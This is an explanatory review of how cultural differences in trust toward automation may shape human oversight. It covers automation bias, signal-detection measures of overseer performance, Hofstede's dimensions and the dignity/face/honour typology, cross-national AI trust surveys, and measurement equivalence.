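# Cultural differences in trust toward automation and their effect on human oversight

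## What does human oversight need from the person who supervises a machine?

Human oversight of automation means that a person can monitor, question, overrule or stop an automated system. For example, a pilot supervises an autopilot, a radiologist reviews scans that software has already marked up, and an office worker approves or rejects a program's recommendations. When a person must approve or decide each case before it takes effect, practitioners call this having a human in the loop. All of these arrangements assume that the person will notice when the system is wrong and act on it. How often that happens depends in part on how much people trust the system. Trust may differ between countries and cultures, so a safeguard that works in one place could work less well in another.

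For decades, engineers and psychologists have studied how people supervise machines in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Lawmakers have taken up the subject more recently, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the overseer's work into monitoring and intervening. In one example, software looks for bleeding in a head scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. To monitor it, the radiologist needs access to the relevant information and must notice and correctly interpret signs that something is wrong. To intervene, the radiologist needs the authority, skill and willingness to overrule the software, and a practical way to do so in the time available.

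Better equipment can meet some of these needs. It is harder to engineer a person's ability to interpret cues and willingness to act on them, because these depend on prior beliefs, tolerance for risk, and the consequences the person expects from a mistake. If populations differ in how they oversee machines, they are likely to differ in these two respects.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, so a person's presence alone does not prove that it works. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by the harm it prevents, and warn that bad arrangements can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

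### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review from which most later work takes its vocabulary, defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain and risky situation. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or leaving it unchecked.

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a sequence borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. Other factors can intervene at every step. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or may distrust it and use it anyway because the workload leaves no choice or because they trust their own judgement even less. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance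 to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add the wish to save time and avoid risk to these factors, and conclude that the relation between trust and reliance is not linear.

A questionnaire about people's attitudes to automation doesn't always predict how well they will supervise it. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's general tendency towards complacency about automation, then had them monitor an automated system. Unexpectedly, when the system's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on complacency caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. This result comes from one condition of one experiment, but Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

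Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed an AI system's advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Most also asked participants for their impressions, such as how much they trusted the system or how confident they felt. The reviewers conclude that these ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the system appropriately. A survey showing that one country trusts AI more than another therefore does not show which country's overseers would catch more errors.

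Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley called these misuse and disuse in a 1997 paper that set the terms for the field. Lee and See give cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human, so an overseer's failure may begin with a designer's or manager's decision.

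Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See add resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks changes in capability. If a system's accuracy fell from 99% to 70% and a user's trust barely moved, resolution would be poor. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment, or to the machine as a whole. Both matter for oversight because good calibration on average is not enough. An overseer who correctly believes that a system is right 95% of the time still has to work out which outputs are wrong.

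### Why people miss errors in a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over contradicting information or one's own checking. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did for a full day. It also leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up.

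Commission errors are hard to count because a person who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, a study of automation bias among users of AI in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases in which someone first had the right answer and then replaced it with the system's wrong one.

The standard explanation for both kinds of error is attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. If a system is right 19 times out of 20, 19 checks out of 20 turn up nothing, while the other work visibly needs doing. Shifting attention away from the machine is sensible on most days and has no bad result until the machine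 fails. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poor at long stretches of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected teams. A warning on the screen is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable for the result. Raees and Papangelis also list some interventions that improved reliance, including designs that force people to think before they accept an answer.

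Bengio and colleagues also describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. The link between attitudes and checking, at least in this task, seems at odds with the complacency scores from 1993. It is only a correlation, however, because the experiment did not randomly assign attitudes.

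### Two numbers for an overseer

Two rates describe how an overseer performs. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the overseer corrects. The false override rate is the share of its right outputs that the overseer rejects. Neither rate is much use alone, because a person who rejected everything would spot every error but also throw away every correct answer.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. At site A, overseers catch 60% of the errors and override 4% of the 950 correct outputs. At site B, they catch 40% of the errors and override 2% of the correct outputs.

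| | Errors missed | Wrong overrides | Total errors | Cost if a missed error counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Site A | 20 | 38 | 58 | 238 |
| Site B | 30 | 19 | 49 | 319 |

If all mistakes count equally, site A does worst of the three. Its staff catch the most errors, but the organisation would make fewer mistakes without them. Site B makes only one fewer mistake than it would with no overseer. This is because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a one-point rise in the false override rate cancels a 19-point rise in the catch rate. Parasuraman and Riley noticed a similar problem with alarms. Designers often set them without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, so the alarms go off falsely and operators stop using them.

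The ranking reverses, with site A overtaking site B, once missing a system error is more than 1.9 times as bad as a wrong override. If it is ten times as bad, as it might be where the error is an undetected haemorrhage, site A's mistakes do the least harm overall and having no overseer is by far the worst choice. Which site has the better overseers therefore depends on how bad each mistake is, and organisations in two countries could reasonably disagree about that.

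None of this shows up in final accuracy, which is nearly the same at site A (94.2%), at site B (95.1%) and with no overseer (95%). Yet accuracy was the most common measure in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, used in 16 of the 22.

### Sensitivity and response threshold

Both rates depend on the overseer's sensitivity and response threshold, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose to separate with signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence. Each output gives the overseer some impression that it might be wrong. This impression is stronger on average for wrong outputs, but some right outputs seem more suspect than some wrong ones. Sensitivity is how well the person's impressions separate wrong outputs from right ones. The response threshold is how strong an impression has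 to be before the person acts on it. Someone who becomes readier to object, with no change in sensitivity, will catch more errors but also override more correct outputs.

The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is z(catch rate) − z(false override rate), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. It is about 2.0 for site A and 1.8 for site B, so the overseers at site A are slightly better at telling good outputs from bad. They are also much quicker to object. If the staff at site B lowered their threshold for objecting until they too overrode 4% of correct outputs, they would catch about 52% of the errors, assuming bell curves of equal width. That would close 12 of the 20 percentage points between the sites with no gain in skill. A manager who saw only the catch rates might send everyone at site B for training, when most of the gap would close if they felt free to object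 sooner.

This distinction matters for comparisons between cultures. Reluctance to contradict an authority would raise the threshold for reporting an error, while less experience with the task would lower sensitivity. Either would reduce the catch rate, but they call for different remedies. Langer and colleagues also apply the method to unfair outputs, where somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count an output as an error. Two groups of overseers with different standards would be looking for different things.

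The rates also can't fully show how a person reached a decision. An overseer may reject a wrong output because they spotted the flaw or because they already had another answer in mind. To tell these apart, researchers in most recent experiments have participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, as in 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review. A radiologist who opens a scan with the suspect region already highlighted never gives that first answer. Twenty of the 22 studies also used novices, such as crowd workers, so there is less evidence on trained overseers than the number of experiments suggests.

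Both rates can change in the same person. Load can affect both, but no one can yet predict how. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that some experiments found more dependence on automation under time pressure and others found less. Regular use of automation may weaken the skill that sensitivity depends on. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI. People who have seen a machine err may develop algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs as well or better. Ibrahim and colleagues list such past errors among the causes of under-reliance.

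Lee and See cautioned in 2004 that findings about trust in automation from one culture may need checking again before anyone applies them to another, and added that very little research had examined this. Their caution raises the questions of whether catch rates and false override rates differ between populations who supervise the same system, and whether those rates worsen differently under load, habit or failure. Two groups of overseers who perform equally well on a quiet day might perform differently when they are busy, or in the week after the system has made a serious mistake.

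## Why might culture change how people supervise machines?

Societies differ in how people treat authority, strangers and broken promises, and people may carry some of those habits over to the machines they supervise. In *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues developed this idea into ten hypotheses about how people would trust and use an automated system, for an experiment with students in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. Chien's 2016 doctoral dissertation from the same project, *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation*, lists thirteen.

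Both lists draw on Hofstede's cultural dimensions and on a newer typology of dignity, face and honour cultures. Few earlier studies had looked at culture and automation together, so most of the supporting evidence concerns trust between people. The predictions therefore rest on the assumption, which may be wrong, that people respond to a machine roughly as they would to a colleague or superior.

### Hofstede's dimensions

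In 1980 the Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede published a method for comparing national cultures, based on surveys of IBM employees from 1967 and 1973. Three of his dimensions are relevant to how people supervise machines.

Power distance is how far members of a society accept an unequal distribution of power. Where it is high, junior people tend to accept instructions from their seniors. They also expect people in authority to be competent and honest, so they watch those people less closely. Individualism is how far people see themselves as independent of the groups they belong to. Under collectivism, its opposite, people belong from birth to close-knit groups that protect them in exchange for loyalty. Uncertainty avoidance is how far members of a society feel threatened by ambiguous situations and seek rules to prevent them.

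| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 40 | 58 | 66 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 46 | 69 | 85 |
| Individualism | 91 | 17 | 37 |

The scale runs from 0 to 100, but a country's score is meaningful only in comparison with another's, according to The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions*. The Culture Factor, a consultancy that publishes a current version of the scores, revised the individualism scores in 2023. The table gives the older figures because Chien and colleagues based their reasoning on them. Individualist countries tend to have low power distance, as Komisarof and Akaliyski note in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism*, so comparing countries can't easily show which of the two is responsible for a difference.

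Hofstede meant the scores to describe societies. "Cultures are not king-size individuals," he wrote. Turkey's power distance score of 66 does not indicate how a particular Turkish radiologist feels about authority, and it may not even describe the students in the experiment. Chien, Lewis and colleagues measured the students' own values in *Relation between Trust Attitudes Toward Automation, Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions, and Big Five Personality Traits*. The Turkish group scored lowest on power distance and the American group highest on uncertainty avoidance, the reverse of their national rankings.

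### Dignity, face and honour cultures

On all three of Hofstede's dimensions, Taiwan is closer to Turkey than to the United States, but the typology of dignity, face and honour puts each country in a different group. *Within- and between-culture variation* (Leung and Cohen, 2011) introduced this typology, which distinguishes cultures partly by whether people regard individual worth as inalienable or as conferred by others.

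In dignity cultures, which researchers usually locate in North America and north-western Europe, people judge themselves by their own standards, and nobody else can take their worth away. In face cultures, usually located in East Asia, worth depends on a person's standing in a stable hierarchy and on how well they fulfil their role. They lose face if others disapprove of them. In honour cultures, usually located in the Middle East, Latin America and around the Mediterranean, worth depends partly on a reputation that people have to defend. Researchers usually explain honour cultures as having arisen where people lived off movable property such as herds and could not count on the law (Vignoles, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues, 2024, *Are Mediterranean societies "cultures of honor?"*).

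Chien and colleagues associate each type of culture with different habits of trust. People in dignity cultures tend to trust others until they have a reason not to, which psychologists call swift trust. In face cultures, institutions watch for and punish people who break norms, so people can deal with each other smoothly without much trust. In honour cultures, hierarchies are unstable and people have little faith in institutions, so trust develops slowly.

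People in honour cultures may also have more betrayal aversion, a dislike of risks that come from other people, beyond a general dislike of risk. Chien and colleagues cite research in which people in the Persian Gulf required more trustworthiness from others than Americans or Swiss did before they would trust them. It is unclear whether this applies to software. Some operators may feel cheated by a faulty program, but others may attribute the fault to bad luck and so have no betrayal to fear.

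The typology has some support. *A Measurement Model for Dignity, Face, and Honor Cultural Norms* (Yao, Ramirez-Marin and colleagues, 2017) presents a questionnaire that distinguished the three types of region in a sample from 26 cultures. Vignoles and colleagues surveyed up to 14 societies, and their results were more mixed. People in the Middle East and North Africa perceived the strongest honour norms in their societies, but Latin European groups were comparable to English-speaking and East Asian ones. The researchers conclude that calling Mediterranean societies "honour cultures" is too simple.

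They also found that the honour values people perceived in their society accounted for several psychological differences between regions, while people's own honour values did not. If oversight works in the same way, a questionnaire about overseers' personal values could miss the pressure they feel from colleagues. In Leung and Cohen's experiments, the type of person most likely to behave with integrity in one culture was the type least likely to do so in another. A personality test that helps employers choose careful overseers in one country might therefore lead them to choose the wrong people elsewhere.

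### How much trust a person starts with

Chien and colleagues expect American operators to start with the most trust, because people in dignity cultures trust quickly. They expect Turkish operators to need more time with a system before they trust it as much as other operators do. They also expect operators in honour cultures to want to know more about how a system works or what it is for, and think they may not use it without that information.

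Power distance suggests the opposite, because people who accept authority should quickly trust the suggestions of a machine they see as authoritative. Turkey has the highest power distance of the three countries. Collectivism might also speed up trust in Taiwan and Turkey, to the extent that people there see the machine as a helper. Chien and colleagues mention both effects but base their hypothesis on the typology. If Americans do start with the most trust, that would support the swift trust argument over the one from power distance.

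They expect uncertainty avoidance to have some effect on trust, especially when a system fails in variable ways, but they don't say in which direction. Either direction seems plausible. Someone who dislikes ambiguity may welcome a machine's clear answer, or may be put off by a machine that is sometimes wrong for no visible reason.

### How much a person checks

Distrust ought to make people check more, so Chien and colleagues predict that operators in honour cultures will monitor automation more than Americans do. They predict the same for face cultures, but the reasoning is weaker. In a face culture, institutions monitor whether people keep to the norms, but that doesn't mean those people will themselves monitor a machine. They might just as well assume that the institution has already checked it.

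Power distance again suggests the opposite, since people who expect authorities to be competent watch them less. Chien predicts that face-culture operators will be more prone to complacency with highly automated systems and will accept recommendations without understanding the basis for them. The dissertation therefore seems to predict both more monitoring and more complacency in the same group. Chien expects no cultural difference in how people use less automated systems, so the two predictions probably can't be reconciled by supposing that Taiwanese operators check more when a machine only advises them and less when it makes most of the decisions.

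People might also look carefully and then defer to the machine anyway, which a count of checks would not reveal. In the drone simulation that Chien and colleagues used, software marked a suspected target, and participants could wait three seconds for a sharper picture before deciding whether to attack. Someone who always waited for the picture and then always agreed with the software would be counted as checking every time but would catch none of its mistakes.

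Chien and colleagues expect workload to have the same effect in every culture. They predict that busier operators will accept more recommendations or check less often.

### How trust falls and recovers after a failure

Chien and colleagues expect people who readily accept authority to be slow to trust it again after a violation. They cite research on how people committed to an institution react when it seems to treat them unfairly. Collectivism could have a similar effect. They also cite Fulmer and Gelfand, who found that people in a collectivist society became less trusting after a violation by a member of their own group than after one by an outsider. Operators in such a society may therefore lose more trust in a machine after it makes errors if they think of it as part of the team.

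Yet Chien and colleagues then hypothesize that operators from face cultures will recover their trust fastest, because they will continue to treat the machine as an authority. They therefore give high power distance as a reason for both slow and fast recovery. Both could happen, since one operator may see an error as a slip by an authority that is still in charge, while another may see it as proof that the machine never deserved that position. Chien and colleagues don't say when to expect each reaction, so either a fast or a slow recovery in Taiwan would fit one of their arguments.

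Their prediction for honour cultures is clearer. Turkish operators should regain trust most slowly and may never return to their original level, because people in unstable hierarchies are slow to give trust or restore it.

Quickly regaining trust after an error can help or harm oversight, depending on whether engineers have fixed the fault. An overseer who stays suspicious after a fix will reject correct outputs and raise the false override rate, while one who forgives quickly when the fault remains is likely to miss the next error.

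### Whether a person will overrule a system that a superior has endorsed

An overseer may suspect that an output is wrong and still let it through. Chien and colleagues predict that when an organisation encourages its staff to use a system, operators in face cultures, such as Taiwan, will trust it and rely on it more than operators elsewhere. They also predict that an unreliable system will lose trust in every culture, but that face-culture operators will be more likely to keep relying on it. If so, Taiwanese operators would report in a survey that they distrusted the system, but the logs would record them accepting its output. They might spot errors as well as anyone else but have a higher threshold for acting on them.

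Chien and colleagues attribute operators' deference in face cultures to high power distance. However, Turkey, an honour culture, scores 66 on Hofstede's power distance index, while Taiwan, a face culture, scores 58, so Turkish operators should defer at least as much as Taiwanese ones. The typology offers a better explanation. Vignoles and colleagues describe how people in face cultures cooperate, restrain themselves and conform to protect their own face and that of people close to them. An operator who rejects the output of a system that a manager chose may embarrass the manager, and may also lose face if the output turns out to be right. People in honour cultures are more likely to confront each other directly, which might make it easier for them to object.

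Self-confidence could also matter. Chien cites a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which operators used automation when they trusted it more than themselves, although a later experiment with a higher level of automation did not find the same pattern. Chien expects operators in dignity and honour cultures to be more self-confident than those in face cultures, and so to rely less on automation. In the published version, Chien and colleagues also expect these operators to be less likely to ignore automation, which is harder to derive because a confident person might well ignore a machine more often.

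To test the prediction about endorsement, researchers would have to tell a random half of participants that their organisation recommends the system. Chien and colleagues varied the software's reliability and the workload in the target-finding task, but not endorsement, so the task provides only indirect evidence.

### What would count against the predictions

A comparison of averages may miss real differences because the effects can cancel out. An overseer who readily accepts authority may trust the machine quickly in the first week, check little and miss errors. After a serious failure, they may become suspicious and reject good outputs. If a manager then insists that the machine is sound, the overseer may go back to accepting everything, whatever they privately think. Over a whole year, their catch rate might look ordinary. Researchers therefore need to measure behaviour separately before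 and after a failure, and with and without a superior's endorsement.

| Prediction | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Trust starts highest in dignity cultures | Before they use the system, Taiwanese or Turkish participants trust automation at least as much as Americans do |
| Honour-culture operators take longest to build trust | Turkish participants reach the same level of trust as the others after equally little use |
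| Honour- and face-culture operators monitor more | Americans check at least as large a share of outputs |
| Face-culture operators keep relying on an unreliable system | Taiwanese reliance drops as much as everyone else's when reliability falls |
| Face-culture operators recover trust fastest and honour-culture operators slowest | Turkish participants regain their earlier trust as soon as Taiwanese participants do |
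| An employer's endorsement has most effect in face cultures | Endorsement raises reliance equally in all three countries |
| Information about a system's purpose has most effect on trust in face cultures | The same information raises trust equally in all three countries |
| Heavy workload makes operators everywhere accept more or check less | In one of the countries, busy operators accept no more recommendations and check just as often |

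Some of these tests are less strict than they look. The prediction that Taiwanese operators will stick with an unreliable system applies only if they see the system as an authority. If they abandoned it as quickly as everyone else, a defender of the theory could say they never saw it as an authority. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask participants, before the machine fails, how they see it.

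The pattern across the three countries could also help to choose between the theories. If Hofstede's dimensions explain how people supervise machines, Taiwanese operators should behave more like Turkish operators than like American ones. If the typology is the better guide, Taiwanese and Turkish operators should differ clearly, above all in how quickly they trust a system and how soon they trust it again after an error. With only one country for each type, though, any difference could also come from something else that differs between the three groups of students.

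## How much does stated trust in AI differ between countries, and can the answers be compared?

Americans should be among the people who trust machines most if the swift trust argument is right, whereas the power distance argument predicts more trust in more hierarchical countries. Surveys of the general public seem to support the power distance argument, since people in India, China, Egypt and Saudi Arabia report more trust in AI than people in most rich countries do. But answers can also differ between countries because people use questionnaires differently, even if they feel the same about machines.

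### The Melbourne and KPMG survey

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid part of the cost. The researchers recruited just over 1,000 people per country from online panels and matched each sample to the population by age, gender and region as far as they could. Everyone read a definition of AI, then answered questions about one of four randomly assigned subjects: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI systems in general.

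Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that 46% of respondents overall said they were willing to trust AI. The share differed widely between the economies that the International Monetary Fund classes as advanced and those it classes as emerging.

| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
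| Accept their use | 65% | 84% |
| Use AI at least every few months | 58% | 80% |
| Have had some AI training | 32% | 50% |
| Believe they can use AI effectively | 51% | 74% |

Trust, acceptance and use were consistently high in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. Among advanced economies, Norway, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia were the most positive. AI use ranged from 92% of people in India and Nigeria to 43% in the Netherlands.

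The gap between the two groups remained after the researchers controlled for age and education. However, the respondents came from online survey panels, and half of the whole sample had been to university. In a country where few people have a degree, panel members may differ from the rest of the population in ways that these controls miss.

It also matters what respondents thought they were trusting. They were told that doctors use healthcare AI to inform decisions, and that managers use hiring AI in the same way. Someone who said they trusted such a system may therefore have been trusting the doctor or manager as well. Four in five respondents said they would be more willing to trust AI if there were safeguards such as human oversight. This is reasonable for a member of the public, but it can't reassure a doctor using the system, who has to provide that oversight.

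Gillespie and colleagues had asked some of the same questions in 17 of these countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By the second survey, people in most of the 17 countries saw AI as less trustworthy and were less willing to rely on it, although more of them were using it at work. In Brazil, the share who felt worried about AI rose from half to 75%, and the share who thought its benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%. The researchers questioned different people each time, so the figures show changes in populations rather than in individuals.

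Comparing Brazil's answers over time avoids some of the problems of comparing them with Germany's, because the language and most habits of answering stay the same. A fall of 27 points in two years also suggests that attitudes to AI can change much faster than the values Hofstede tried to measure.

### Willingness to delegate and fear

Trusting AI in general differs from letting it do a particular job. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries about four such jobs. The answers date from July and August 2023, earlier than the Melbourne ones, although the paper was published later. Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or somewhat, but had no neutral option.

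| What respondents would do | Average share who agreed | Lowest and highest country |
|---|---|---|
| Use an AI companion for support in day-to-day tasks | 75.7% | 50.8% and 89.2% |
| Talk through a minor mental health challenge with a chatbot | 60.6% | 33.0% and 85.9% |
| Let their child be taught by an AI teacher | 49.8% | 24.9% and 77.4% |
| Let themselves be diagnosed by an AI doctor | 45.3% | 25.6% and 71.3% |

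When the researchers adjusted for gender, trust in online information, optimism, life satisfaction, anxiety and loneliness, the variation between countries fell by about 28%. The most and least willing countries were still nearly 30 percentage points apart, with Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China towards the top and France, Sweden and the United Kingdom towards the bottom.

The remaining 30 points include everything that the researchers did not measure, from the state of local health services to the way people answer surveys, so they can't be attributed to culture alone. Yankouskaya and colleagues also caution that neither the survey's design nor its weighting was suited to inferences across countries.

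In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues measured fear of AI rather than trust in it. They asked 500 people in each of 20 countries to rate, from 0 to 100, how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53.

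To check whether these differences were due to chance, they built 20 artificial countries by drawing answers at random from the whole pool. Depending on the occupation, the variance was 1.0 to 4.2 between the artificial countries and 13.2 to 37.1 between the real ones. So the national differences in answers are real but not huge, since a variance of that size puts a typical country about four to six points from the average.

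Dong and colleagues also looked for links between fear and several of Hofstede's dimensions, including power distance and individualism, and found no significant correlation for any occupation. This counts against a strong effect of either, but a moderate effect is still possible because with only 20 countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant.

India and Saudi Arabia are among the countries that trust AI most and are most willing to delegate to it, yet, puzzlingly, they are also among the most afraid of it. China is also trusting and willing to delegate, but it is among the least afraid.

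There may be no contradiction, because people can find a machine both competent and frightening. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire with large samples in China and the United States and found that perceived risk was a separate dimension from trust in AI's competence. A capable AI judge may well alarm people more than an incapable one. Alternatively, people in India and Saudi Arabia may tend to give high answers whatever the question.

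### How people use a questionnaire

Survey researchers call habits of this kind response styles. One is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. All four statements in the delegation survey described handing a role over to AI, so a person who agrees with everything would count as willing to delegate all four. Researchers usually address this by including statements with the opposite meaning, such as "I would refuse a diagnosis from an AI doctor". Someone who agrees with both that statement and its opposite is probably showing acquiescence rather than an opinion about AI doctors.

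Comparing trust with fear is a rough version of the same check. People who tend to give high answers to any question would report both high trust and high fear, as respondents in India and Saudi Arabia do. It is harder to explain China's high trust and low fear this way. The evidence that people view AI favourably is therefore somewhat stronger for China than for India, although the surveys asked different people at different times.

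Another response style is a preference for the middle of the scale or for its ends. Avoiding the ends moves a country's average toward the midpoint, whether its views are favourable or unfavourable. The least fearful countries averaged below 53 on a scale with a midpoint of 50, so some of their apparent calm could come from respondents who chose the middle out of habit.

Ranking the answers within each country removes much of this problem, since a habit of answering high or low affects every occupation. Dong and colleagues point out that other researchers can convert their data this way. The resulting patterns are more reliable than a ranking of countries by fear. AI judges were the most or second most feared of the six occupations in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17.

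People may also answer by comparing themselves with those around them, which psychologists call the reference-group effect. When people are asked how good they are with technology, someone in a city where everybody pays by phone may say "average", while someone with the same skills in a less digital town says "very good". As a result, a real difference between the two places can disappear from the averages or even reverse.

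This might explain an odd result in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 52 people from Germany and 60 from China, recruited largely through personal networks. The German participants rated themselves readier for technology than the Chinese participants did (4.51 against 4.06), even though the Chinese participants took a much more favourable view of what AI might do.

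That favourable view appeared only when the questions were concrete. The two groups scored almost the same on a general scale of positive attitudes to AI, with 4.32 for Germany and 4.34 for China. Brauner and colleagues also showed each participant 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within a decade, such as raising living standards or supervising private life. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average value rating for these prospects was about +20 among the Chinese participants and about −12 among the German participants.

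The survey can't establish what Germans or Chinese people think, because only about a dozen people per country judged each statement, and most were young and well educated. But its German and Chinese participants looked similar on one measure and very different on another. General questions leave people more room than concrete ones to choose their own examples and standard of comparison. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest using short, identical scenarios for this reason.

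To compare themselves with their compatriots, people also need some idea of what their compatriots think. Dong and colleagues asked participants to estimate how afraid most people in their country were. Participants who were more afraid themselves tended to give higher estimates, and in every country more than half of the estimates were too high. The researchers offered a reward for accuracy in South Korea and the United Kingdom, but it did not significantly improve the estimates. If people judge their own trust against that of their compatriots, they may be relying on a largely mistaken idea of what their compatriots think.

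### Three levels of measurement equivalence

Measurement equivalence means that a questionnaire score means the same thing in every group. Researchers usually test it by modelling each answer as a starting point plus a response to the underlying attitude:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude

Suppose attitudes to AI run from 0 to 10, and a survey offers answers from 1 to 5. The intercept is the answer people would give if their attitude were zero, and the loading is how much the answer rises with each one-point rise in attitude.

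| | Formula | Average answer if attitude is 5 | Average answer if attitude is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.5 + 0.3 × attitude | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Country B | 2.0 + 0.3 × attitude | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Country C | 2.0 + 0.2 × attitude | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The lowest level, configural equivalence, requires only that questions form the same groups in each country, such as one group about competence and another about risk. Metric equivalence also requires equal loadings, so that a given change in attitude changes the answers by the same amount in every country. Scalar equivalence also requires equal intercepts, so that people with the same attitude give the same answer in every country.

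Countries A and B have equal loadings but different intercepts. If people in both countries have an attitude of 5, those in B score half a point higher and look more trusting. They would look more trusting even if their attitude were only 4, because they would average 3.2, compared with 3.0 in A. A researcher could still compare changes between A and B, since a two-step rise in attitude adds 0.6 to the score in both countries. In country C the same rise adds only 0.4, so even changes are not comparable with those in A.

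A bias of half a point can have a large effect on results because surveys often report the share of people above a cut-off. Suppose answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and 39% of people in country A count as trusting. If people in country B have the same attitudes but answer half a point higher, 59% of them would count as trusting. The gap in the Melbourne survey was 39% to 57%. A bias of about half a point would be enough to produce that gap, though this does not show that habits of answering did produce it.

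Surveys often pass the test for equal loadings but fail the one for equal intercepts. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of support for military AI in nine countries, reports that forcing the loadings to be equal lowered a standard index of model fit by only 0.002. When the model treated support as a single attitude, forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered the index by 0.015, more than the usual limit of 0.01. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether the same factors predict support in each country, but risky to rank the countries by average support.

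The questionnaire that Sun and colleagues tested in China and the United States did a little better. Its loadings were equivalent between the two countries, and the researchers obtained partial equivalence of intercepts by letting them differ for the problem questions. A statistical model can then estimate the difference in underlying trust from the remaining questions, but comparing the countries by their total scores could still mislead. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) finds signs that scores from a global survey of trust in scientists are also not equivalent across countries.

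A survey can pass the test for intercepts even if its trust scores are not comparable between countries. The test detects questions that behave differently from the others. If acquiescence raises every answer in a country by the same amount, no question stands out, and the whole shift appears in the model as a real difference in trust. Researchers can detect this bias only with statements worded in opposite directions or with evidence other than ratings.

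Equivalence also doesn't make up for a poor sample. Sun and colleagues surveyed two groups of Americans, recruited through the same online platform within about six months of each other. The first group rated the importance of generative AI in their daily lives at 2.94 on average, and the second at 4.87. The Chinese group compared with the second averaged 5.77, so the two American groups differed about twice as much as the second American group and the Chinese group did.

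### A trust scale in English, Chinese and Turkish

Chien tried to solve the problem for automation by designing a scale for use across cultures from the start. The scale began with items from existing questionnaires about trust and technology, which online workers helped reduce to 50. Another 311 people in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey then answered them. This round was uneven because the Americans were students at an army war college who rated military automation and an iPad, while the Taiwanese and Turkish students rated smartphones and GPS.

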